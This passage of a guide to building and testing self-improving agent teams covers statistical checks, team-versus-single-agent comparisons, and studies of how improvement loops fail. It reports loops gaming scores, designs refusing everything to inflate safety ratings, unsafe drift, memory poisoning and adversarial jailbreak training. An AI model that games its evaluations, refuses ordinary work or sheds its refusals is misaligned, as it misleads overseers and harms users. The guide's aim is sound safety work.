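| Either | Yes | A few per task | No | Return test results to the responsible agent and retry |
| No | No | Dozens | Yes | Reflection, with a person approving each lesson |
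| No | Yes | Hundreds | Yes | Reflection, with a trial of each change on other tasks |
| No | Yes | Thousands | Yes | Prompt search, then a search over designs, then prompts again |
| Yes | Yes | Thousands | Yes | Fine-tuning on successful runs, then reinforcement learning |
| Yes | No | Thousands | Yes | Training with a judge, checked regularly against known answers |

Builders without a verifier should first try to make one, even if it covers only part of the task, because a model's criticism can be worse than no feedback, as it was for EvoMAC on games. Fixed rules are useful additions to any row, for example to limit the size of a memory, but they can't supply new ideas.

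Suppose the example team runs on a commercial model, so its weights are out of reach. It has the hidden tests as a verifier, the builder can afford 2,000 more runs, and the improvement has to last. This matches the fourth row. The builder sets aside 50 of the 100 tasks for comparisons and lets a reflector read the failures on the other 50, which number about 20. The budget could then cover three steps:

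1. Ten prompt edits, such as the tester's line about repeated values, each tested twice on the 50 comparison tasks (1,000 runs).
2. Four designs, including one with a link from the tester to the planner and one without a planner, each tested three times (600 runs).
3. Four further prompt edits for the winning design, each tested twice (400 runs).

If the team ran on an open model instead, the builder could have the team attempt each task eight times, keep at most two successes per task, and fine-tune the model on the resulting 160. The builder could then use reinforcement learning on the 40 medium and hard tasks. Neither method gets a training signal from the ten tasks that the team never solves, so the builder should use those to try out new tools and team designs.

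## Testing whether the system has improved

A builder who spends 2,000 runs in this way ends up with a changed team and, usually, a higher score. Two different claims could follow. To show that the loop improved the team, the builder has to compare the new team with the unchanged one. To show that a team is worth running at all, the builder has to compare it with a single agent that gets equal resources. The answers can differ:

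| Unchanged team | Improved team | Single agent, equal resources | Did the loop help? | Which to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 70% | Yes | Single agent |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | No | Unchanged team |
| 60% | 66% | 52% | Yes | Improved team |

Hao and colleagues made both comparisons for Meta-Team, but many papers make only one.

### The test in order

1. Fix the tasks, the scoring and the budget before seeing any results.
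2. Divide the tasks into three sets. The loop learns from the practice tasks and uses the comparison tasks to choose between versions. It never sees the test tasks.
3. Run the unchanged team, the improved team and a single agent on the same test tasks. Give all three the same tools, and let the single agent use as many tokens as the improved team.
4. Repeat every run several times, and repeat the improvement itself at least once from the same starting team.
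5. Add up the cost of the improvement, including rejected versions and the model calls for reflection and judging.

The example team's 100 tasks can't serve as test tasks, because the builder used 50 for practice and 50 for comparisons. The test needs new tasks of the same kinds, and they stay useful only while nobody changes the team based on the results. If the builder reads the test failures, edits the tester's prompt and runs the test again, the new tasks have become practice tasks. New tasks also won't show whether the team has learned to game the score, because they are scored the same way.

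Repeating the whole improvement process, not just the test runs, shows whether the process works reliably or succeeded once by chance. ABSTRAL's second set of searches, for example, peaked lower than its first.

The cost matters because the unchanged team could have spent the same money on extra attempts. El and colleagues' break-even formula converts this cost into a number of tasks. Costs should be reported alongside scores. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a single agent to operate business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent that clicked through web pages completed 72.2% of tasks at $3.29 each, while one that typed commands completed 72.7% at $0.56 each. The paper's results table highlights every score within one standard error of the best, which discourages readers from treating a half-point difference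 as a real lead.

### A rise from 60 to 66 tasks

Suppose the old team solves 60 of 100 test tasks and the new team solves 66 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is:

√( 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100 ) ≈ 0.068

The gain of 6 points is smaller than one standard error (6.8 points). The 95% interval for the true change runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 19, so the result is compatible with a loop that had no effect or made the system somewhat worse.

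Running both teams on the same 100 tasks gives a sharper answer, because only the tasks on which they differ matter. A rise from 60 to 66 can come about in several ways:

| Newly solved | Newly failed | Standard error of the gain | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the teams are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 points | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 3.7 points | 18% |
| 24 | 18 | 6.5 points | 44% |

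A builder should therefore report how many tasks the change fixed and how many it broke. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points requires about 1,000 tasks per team if the teams attempt different tasks, or about 300 if they attempt the same tasks and the changes in results follow the pattern in the middle row.

### The best of 20 equal candidates

Now suppose a search produces 20 candidate teams that all truly solve 60% of tasks. On 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies about 1.87 standard errors above the true value on average:

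60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69

The search appears to have gained 9 points, but the winner's score will fall back to about 60 on new tasks. The inflation is smaller if all candidates attempt the same tasks, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposed standard for comparing teams with single agents, simulated searches for the best of 20 designs, none of which was better than the baseline. The winner's lead over the baseline was 6.9 points larger on the 100 tasks used to choose it than on 250 new tasks. A builder who skipped the new tasks would have wrongly announced an improvement in 24.6% of the searches, compared with 2.0% for one who used them. The search and final comparison together used 5.83 times as many tokens as the final comparison alone.

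This problem has affected published results. In the original ADAS experiment on ARC, Hu and colleagues chose designs by their test scores, and later designs seemed to get steadily better. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran the ADAS search on science questions in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. They found that validation scores often peaked early and then fell, as they would if the best designs had scored well partly by luck.

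### What counts as equal resources

A team makes many model calls, so comparing it with one answer from one agent mixes the benefit of teamwork with the benefit of extra computation. Self-consistency is a fairer baseline if the single agent gets enough samples. For K agents that debate for T rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of single-agent samples that use as many tokens:

k = K × T + ( T − 1 ) × K × ( K − 1 ) × r

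Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, with the prompt making up the rest. Three agents over two rounds make six calls. In the second round, each agent also reads the answers of the other two, which adds six answers to the input. If r is 0.5, each of those costs half a sample:

k = 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9

A vote among three samples, one for each agent on the team, would therefore give the single agent only a third of the team's tokens. Five agents working over three rounds use as many tokens as 35 samples. The formula applies to teams in which every agent reads every other agent's latest answer. The planner, coder and tester exchange fewer messages, so whoever builds that team should add up the tokens in the logs instead.

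Exact equality is often unnecessary. *PACE* sets a rule that depends on the claim:

- To credit the team with a gain, the single agent must have used at least as many resources and still done worse.
- To rule out a gain, it is enough that a single agent did as well with no more resources.

Suppose the team solves 66% of tasks and uses as much compute as nine samples from one agent. If the agent reaches 67% with five samples, the builder can stop testing, because the team offers no advantage on those tasks. If it reaches only 62% with five, the builder can't tell whether the team is better until the agent has been tested with nine.

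The rule applies separately to each resource, and *PACE* lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of samples, and calls to tools or verifiers. The builder has to choose which to match before seeing the results. Tool calls are easy to overlook. The single agent in the example can't take a majority vote, because two correct programs are rarely identical, but it could write nine programs, run tests on each as the tester does, and submit one that passes.

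### Six automatic design methods against a five-sample vote

Jwalapuram and colleagues compared this kind of baseline with six methods that automatically design teams of agents: DyLAN, MAS-ZERO, ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra, which uses reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator. The single agent's answer was the majority vote over five samples. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now more than a year old.

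The table shows accuracy with GPT-5 and the total cost, including any search. HLE-Maths contains very hard mathematics questions, and BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions about a fixed collection of documents.

| Benchmark | Five-sample vote | AFlow | ADAS | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.4% ($46) | 84.1% ($275) | 85.2% ($832) | MaAS, 87.0% ($39) |
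| HLE-Maths | 33.9% ($116) | 32.7% ($785) | 34.6% ($847) | MAS-ZERO, 38.2% ($1,288) |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 57.1% ($286) | 39.1% ($998) | 27.2% ($125) | DyLAN, 56.0% ($227) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% ($67) | 75.8% ($190) | 67.6% ($650) | MaAS, 81.6% ($126) |

The vote beat the best of six methods on three of the four benchmarks, even though comparing it with the best one favours the automatic methods. The paper describes the automatic methods as up to ten times as expensive, but some ratios in its results are higher. For example, ADAS cost 18 times as much as the vote on GPQA-Diamond. On SWE-bench Lite, AFlow and ADAS also did worse than a single GPT-5 answer, which scored 43.9%.

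Hard mathematics was the main exception. With GPT-5, MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6%, nearly as high as MAS-ZERO, and cost $147, a ninth as much. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DyLAN scored 32.1%, compared with 26.2% for the vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before a complex team can help it. The test had 168 questions, so each of these leads is ten questions or fewer.

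The researchers also examined the systems these methods built. Half of AFlow's 14 final programs ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is an existing method called self-consistency. DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Giving them all the same general role worked slightly better than giving them expert roles (54.4% against 53.4%). MAS-ZERO's verifier favoured the candidates listed first, and less than 15% of its final choices came from the later search rounds. MAS-Orchestra used debate more for GPQA-Diamond than for the harder HLE-Maths.

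To check whether the benchmarks were unsuited to teams, Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that should suit them. Each of its 588 problems gives share prices and the trades of two to six investors. The task is to find which investor could first or last have reached a profit target, and agents can work on different investors in parallel. The researchers also designed a team by hand. One agent parses the question, another extracts prices and dates, and a third does the calculations. An ordinary Python program coordinates the agents and picks the winning investor.

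| Model | Five-sample vote | Best automatic method | Expert-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | No significant gain | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 63.0% | 96.5% |

With GPT-5, the expert team cost $555 and the vote cost $478, so the large gain did not come from a much larger budget. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the two systems had different tools. The single agent had no program to coordinate its work or compare the investors, and giving it one might close much of the gap.

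The abstract's claim that automatic teams "consistently underperform" is too strong for the results. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat the vote by about 4 points with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less. Several choices also favoured the vote. Its scores are the best the researchers observed across several entries. The searches had only 32 validation tasks, so the score of a design that solves 85% has a standard error of about 6 points. ADAS with GPT-5 ran for 5 to 15 rounds on most benchmarks instead of the usual 30. The methods might find better designs with more tasks and time, at a higher cost.

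### Nine studies under one set of rules

For *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 team configurations from nine studies and sorted the comparisons by the baseline each one used:

| Single-agent baseline | Comparisons | Team's average lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 358 | −3.2 |
| Several samples | 360 | −5.1 |
| Equal limit on steps or thinking tokens | 114 | −1.2 |
| Several samples or an equal limit | 474 | −4.2 |

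The main result is the −4.2 in the last row (−0.042 in the paper). The team did not beat the single agent in 74% of these comparisons. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team had beaten a single answer, it lost its lead when the single agent could use several samples. Most of those 53 leads had been within the margin of error.

The average describes only these nine studies, not teams in general. Six of them were designed to audit claims about teams. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the difference shrinks to −2.9 points. The average also doesn't independently confirm *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, because that paper is one of the nine. The comparisons with an equal limit show only a small deficit and come from just two studies.

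*PACE* also includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five agents that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000 tokens. The agents all received the same question, so their messages could add computation but no new evidence. The debating agents also unanimously agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of cases, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

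In a second task, each agent saw only part of the evidence, so communication should have helped. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote with nearly as many tokens scored 1.0%. But a control in which the agents received messages about other questions scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing among four options, although it used 48% more tokens than the real debate. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. Beating an equal-budget vote therefore doesn't show that the content of the messages helped.

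### A result in favour of teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about self-consistency in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested four methods with many settings on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using Llama 3.1 70B. In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer, the agents in each later layer read and combine the previous layer's answers, and a last agent writes the final answer.

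| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Self-consistency stopped improving at around 10 samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. This supports using a team when the computing budget is large. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets below about three times the computation of a single answer.

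Mixture-of-agents scored only 2.7 points higher than self-consistency, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the result as undetermined, objecting that the comparison used settings with similar estimated computation but did not match computation question by question.

The two papers also measure computation differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time, and under their formulas the 70B model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. *PACE* counts tokens read and written equally. Three agents over two rounds use as much computation as nine samples by token count, but only as much as about 6.4 samples by estimated time, because most of the extra tokens are messages that the agents read. A builder who pays per token should use the provider's prices for input and output, and one who rents processors to run the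 model should measure time.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. No setting with the 8B version of Llama reached 53%, even when it used more computation than a single answer from the 70B version.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether the type of task explains such disagreements. They compared a single agent with four team designs in 260 configurations, using nine models and keeping the prompts and tools the same. The averages for the single agent and the best team were:

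| Task | Single agent | Best team | How the best team worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | An orchestrator directed the others |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Agents discussed as equals |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Agents discussed as equals |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% | Orchestrator and discussion |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Orchestrator and discussion |

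Financial analysis is easy to divide because separate agents can study the news, the company's filings and its operations. Crafting requires a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages about work that didn't need dividing. On command-line tasks, agents that worked separately gained less than a point, and a team with an orchestrator lost almost 7.

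Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they report that this threshold predicted correctly in 94% of validation configurations on software repairs and command-line tasks. They call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The office tasks are an exception, since extra agents gave a small gain even though a single agent already solved 62.9% of them.

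The study gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Under the *PACE* rule, the teams' losses are therefore better evidence than their gains. If a single agent wins with fewer tokens, the team was unnecessary, but part of the teams' gain in financial analysis may come from the extra tokens.

The coder in the example team solves 40 of 100 tasks alone, which is below the threshold, so a team is worth trying. The full team solves 60, but this doesn't yet show that teamwork helps, because the coder made only one attempt at each task.

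### Testing the loop apart from the team

Most of this evidence is about whether teams beat single agents, but an improvement loop can make a team better even if it still loses to a single agent. The loop can also improve a single agent, so for a fair comparison, the single agent should get its own share of the improvement budget. In one CoMAS test, training a single agent raised the score about as much as training four. Comparing the trained team with an untrained agent would have made a gain that training alone could produce look like a benefit of teamwork.

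A control like the one with irrelevant messages can also test an improvement loop. The builder runs a second copy of the loop with the same budget but gives the reflector logs from unrelated tasks. If the second copy improves the team as much as the first, the gain came from trying many versions or from general advice, not from diagnosing failures.

With both additions, the full test for the example team has five systems: the unchanged team, the improved team, the team produced by the control loop, and the single agent before and after its own improvement. Running each system three times on 300 tasks takes 4,500 runs, more than twice the number budgeted for the improvement. A builder who can't do that many should compare the improved team with only the unchanged team and the improved single agent. The control loop can be dropped because it helps more with explaining a gain than with deciding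 which system to use.

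## How self-improvement goes wrong and how it shows

A test on new tasks can show that a team solves more of them, but it can't reveal harm that the score doesn't measure. A team that now solves 66 tasks instead of 60 may also have started to write malware on request, or lost a skill that the test doesn't cover.

### Gaming the score

A self-improvement loop keeps changes that raise its score, even if they don't achieve what the builder wanted. Suppose the example team has no hidden tests, so the loop scores it by the share of programs that the tester approves. A new prompt that tells the tester to approve any program that runs will raise the score, and the loop will keep it, without any agent intending to cheat. The builder can detect this with a second measure. If approvals rise from 70% to 95% while a manual check of some programs still finds that 60% work, the programs have not improved.

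Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, found such gaming in a search that scores whole team designs on both ability and safety:

1. The search starts from the seven hand-written designs used in ADAS.
2. Each design answers questions from an ability benchmark and responds to 100 harmful requests, reworded to get past a model's refusals. A judge model scores these responses for safety.
3. The software groups similar designs. Within each group it keeps the Pareto front, which is every design that no other design beats on one score while at least matching it on the other.
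4. A meta-agent changes one of these designs or combines two, and produces ten new designs per generation.

Rosser and Foerster ran three 20-generation searches, each with a different ability benchmark. They also measured helpfulness with questions that people often answer incorrectly. The starting designs scored at most 40.8 on safety and about 86 on helpfulness.

| Design | Ability | Best starting ability | Safety | Helpfulness |
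|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, selected | 62.0 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU, selected | 84.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA, selected | 36.8 | 32.4 | 49.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA, highest safety score | 31.2 | 32.4 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

The design in the last row looked safe because it gave unhelpful answers. Rosser and Foerster report that such designs refuse any question outside their field. One of the edits they offered the meta-agent was a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects harm. A fail-safe that triggers too easily would produce these refusals.

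The helpfulness test exposed the problem, and the researchers excluded designs that gamed the safety score. Adding helpfulness to the total would not have been enough, because the refusing design's three scores add up to 176.0, more than the selected design's 172.8. A builder should instead require every design to meet a minimum helpfulness score.

The paper's headline result is a 79.4% average gain in safety over the safest starting design, from 40.8 to 73.2. The paper also describes ability as maintained or improved, but on DROP the selected design scored 16 points below the best starting design.

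In another search, Rosser and Foerster rewarded harmful responses. After ten generations, the most harmful design complied with 81.6% of the requests, compared with 76.8% for the most harmful starting design. This difference was within the margin of error. Searching for ability alone did not consistently make designs less safe either.

### Loss of safety without an attacker

Other self-improving systems did become less safe when nobody was trying to make them so. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution and tested it separately for weights, memory, tools and workflow. The table shows how often agents refused harmful requests, and how often they did so after the researchers added a warning to the prompt:

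| What changed | Request | Before | After | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools | Adopt a tool with hidden malicious code | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |

Models whose weights were trained on tasks they had written themselves became less safe in every case, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues tested two models every 10 steps over 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

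*Memory.* The agent in the table had stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents follow past experience too uncritically, so they warned the agent to treat memories as references, not rules. In a simulated customer service job, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety suddenly collapsed.

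The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in which a habit had earned good ratings in the past but was wrong for the present user. In one, a medical agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound. Agents acted against the interests of users or their employer in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. The warning reduced the 71.8% rate to 51.4%.

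*Tools.* An agent may write a tool for a harmless task and later reuse it where security matters. For example, a tool that unpacks any archive may let a malicious archive overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 such cases, the outcome was unsafe 65.5% of the time. The problem is therefore common, but this figure doesn't measure how much riskier it is to reuse a tool than to write a new one each time.

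AFlow optimized a workflow for ordinary coding problems. The resulting workflow, which wrote three solutions and picked one, looked harmless. But the selection step favoured detailed solutions, and when the request was for malware, the most detailed solution was often the most harmful.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) traces a case in which an agent completed a malicious request, saved the method as a skill and used a saved skill in a new session. Nobody could have detected this from the agent's success rate, because the unsafe work counted as a success. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how selection can remove safety tools. In the example team, a step that scans programs for security flaws requires an extra call and never raises the number of tasks solved, so a loop that penalizes extra calls will eventually drop it.

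Searching for ability alone consistently reduced safety in AFlow but not in AgentBreeder, so a builder can't assume that either result will hold for a new system. A builder can test for this by sending every version the same set of harmful and harmless requests. If a later version refuses fewer of the harmful requests, it has become less safe, and if it refuses more of the harmless ones, it is gaming the safety score.

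### False lessons in shared memory

If the false lesson about the date library enters a shared memory, the planner writes plans that avoid the library, and the tester rejects programs that use it. Their agreement looks like independent confirmation, although both rely on the same bad diagnosis. Qi and colleagues warn that such errors can cascade through later rounds and obscure their original cause.

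An attacker can plant a false lesson in an agent's memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents with contaminated memories and biased user feedback, both of which made models less safe. When the researchers removed the memory and asked the same questions, the rate of unsafe responses dropped substantially. If a team of agents does better on some tasks with its memory switched off, the lessons it retrieves for those tasks are the first thing to check.

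According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), controls that stop a bad action usually do not repair the memory or workflow that caused it. The system should therefore store the source of each lesson, so that the builder can delete a false lesson and any later ones that depend on it.

### Giving up correct answers under pressure

Errors can also spread within a single run when an agent abandons a correct answer because its peers disagree. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo) reports that teams turned correct answers into incorrect ones at rates of 44% to 98%, depending on the conditions. Models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern, so training to follow instructions is not the cause. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) found that debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than one copy working alone.

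Ordinary reinforcement learning can leave an agent dependent on its peers. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained a small model alongside one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong. The model saw its peers' answers but not their reasoning, and it solved 73.0% of mathematics problems. When both peers were wrong, it solved 5.4%, while the same model trained without peers solved 64.9%.

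Their remedy, Epistemic Context Learning (ECL), separates the question of whom to trust from the question of what to answer:

1. The model reads how each peer answered five earlier questions and names the most reliable peer. It does not yet see the current question, so a persuasive new argument can't influence this choice.
2. It then receives its own assessment of the peers, the current question and their answers to it, and writes a final answer.

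For small models, reinforcement learning rewards choosing the right peer in step 1 and answering correctly in step 2. The history does not include the correct answers, so the model has to judge the earlier answers itself.

In the hardest test, three of four peers argued for wrong answers and the fourth was always right. These are the results on 90 MMLU-Pro questions:

| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With ECL |
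|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

The paper emphasizes that Qwen3 4B with ECL beat a model about eight times its size that had no history, but only the small model had been trained on this task. Every test also included a reliable peer. When the researchers made that peer give a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. ECL therefore protects against unreliable peers with a poor record, but it increases the danger when a trusted peer later fails. A team with a verifier could reduce this risk by updating each agent's record after every task.

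### Forgetting

Training a model on one kind of task can erase its skill at another, because both depend on the same weights. If the example team trains its shared model only on programs, the planner may get worse at reading long instructions.

To measure forgetting, a builder tests old skills before and after training:

forgetting = score on old tasks before training − score on old tasks after training

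Suppose training raises the team's programming score from 60 to 66 but lowers its data analysis score from 70 to 58. The forgetting is 12 points, and testing only programming would miss it. Repeating the test during training, as Shao and colleagues did with safety, also shows when a skill began to decline.

Refusing harmful requests is one of the skills a model can forget. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training on tasks chosen to address its own failures, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the phishing links.

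A builder who keeps the original weights can undo the damage. Adapters make this easy because they leave those weights unchanged, and the software can switch them off for tasks where they make the model worse. Training can also penalize changes that move the model's outputs far from the original's, but the builder still has to test the old skills, because the penalty limits overall change without protecting any particular skill.

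### Training against attackers that also learn

Safety can be part of the training instead of a repair afterwards. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, train attacking and defending agents together. The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples of prompts that get past a model's safety training. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for new prompts that make the team produce harmful output. The defenders have to resist these prompts and solve mathematics problems:

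defender's reward = α × safety + β × task success + formatting reward

Safety and task success are each scored 1 or −1. In the first half of training, the weight on safety (α) is 1 and the weight on task success (β) is 0.5. The weights are swapped in the second half. Leaving formatting aside, an agent that is always safe but never solves the task earns 0.5 at first and −0.5 later. This discourages the refusals that gamed AgentBreeder's safety score. The swap also gives a correct but unsafe response 0.5 in the second half, so the order of the two phases may matter.

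Each agent's advantage is its own reward minus the average reward for its side. Defenders that trained against evolving attackers were about 12% less vulnerable to one kind of attack than those that trained against a fixed set of prompts. For two other kinds of attack, the difference was marginal.

The table shows results for three 7B agents that can all exchange messages. A guard agent is an extra agent that inspects and corrects every message.

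| Attack and task | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Agents that acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| False messages, mathematics | None | 33.3% | 67.8% |
| | Guard agent | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| | AdvEvo-MARL | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Altered user request, programming | None | 34.9% | 60.9% |
| | Guard agent | 17.9% | 39.6% |
| | AdvEvo-MARL | 14.9% | 40.5% |

AdvEvo-MARL greatly reduced successful attacks, but a guard agent did nearly as well. The paper says that fewer than 35% of agents acted unsafely in every setting, yet its results show about 50% for the 3B model. Many agents were still misled even when the team's final output was safe, which matters if an agent can send an email or delete a file before the team finishes.

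Task performance suffered little. The 3B model's accuracy fell by at most 3%, while the 7B model did slightly better than before on mathematics, science and programming. Because the training used only mathematics problems, the science and programming results also serve as a check for forgetting, and the 7B model showed no sign of it. Its gains don't prove that safety training leaves performance unharmed, however, since practice on mathematics could have offset some of the loss.

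### Safeguards for the loop

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards on programs that check permissions before they act. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them more efficient. One edited program saved the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed. It passed every test. The researchers then introduced a rule under which a user could lose permission without a change to the token. The edited program kept acting without permission, while the original, which checked every time, remained correct.

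In 22 of 48 searches, the loop kept selecting an unsafe program because it relied on scores from before the rule changed, even though the archive for each of those searches already contained a correct program. Rescoring the stored programs under the new rule led the loop to select a fully correct program in all 48 searches. Independent tests kept out of the loop still found three of the final 48 programs unsafe, so hidden tests were necessary even after rescoring.

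Detecting a failure did not always fix it. In 14 cases, the current program was unsafe and both proposed replacements also failed the tests. The rule of keeping the current program when nothing passed left the unsafe one running all 14 times, while returning to the original program restored safety every time.

For the example team, these results suggest the following procedure for each generation:

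1. Save the prompts, memories, weights and links as a numbered version.
2. Have a separate program, which the loop cannot edit, run the hidden tests, the harmful and harmless requests, and the tests of old skills.
3. Put the new version into use only if it passes all of them.
4. If the tests or rules change, rescore the stored versions before using any of them.
5. If the current version fails and no replacement passes, return to a stored version that passes today's tests. If there is none, stop the team.

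The evidence for these safeguards varies:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Evaluator that the loop cannot edit | Used in practice, but without a comparison to show its effect |
| Hidden tests | Found unsafe programs that the regular tests had passed |
| Safety test at each generation | Selected safe programs on the regular tests when applied to the version in use |
| Versions and rollback | Restored safety when every new proposal failed |
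| Minimum helpfulness | The measure exposed refusing designs, but a fixed minimum is untested |
| Security scan of new tools | Proposed by Shao and colleagues, who did not test it |

The evaluator in the first row comes from *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), which describes an agent that edits the software around its own model. The system's safeguards, including a scan of the agent's runs for attempts to game the score, are all in parts that the agent can't change. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposed a safety test before each new version takes over as the meta-agent.

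Zhang and colleagues tested individual programs, so the effect on a whole team is less certain. In their main study, testing every version and rolling back failures still left savings of more than 43% in running costs, excluding the cost of the tests.
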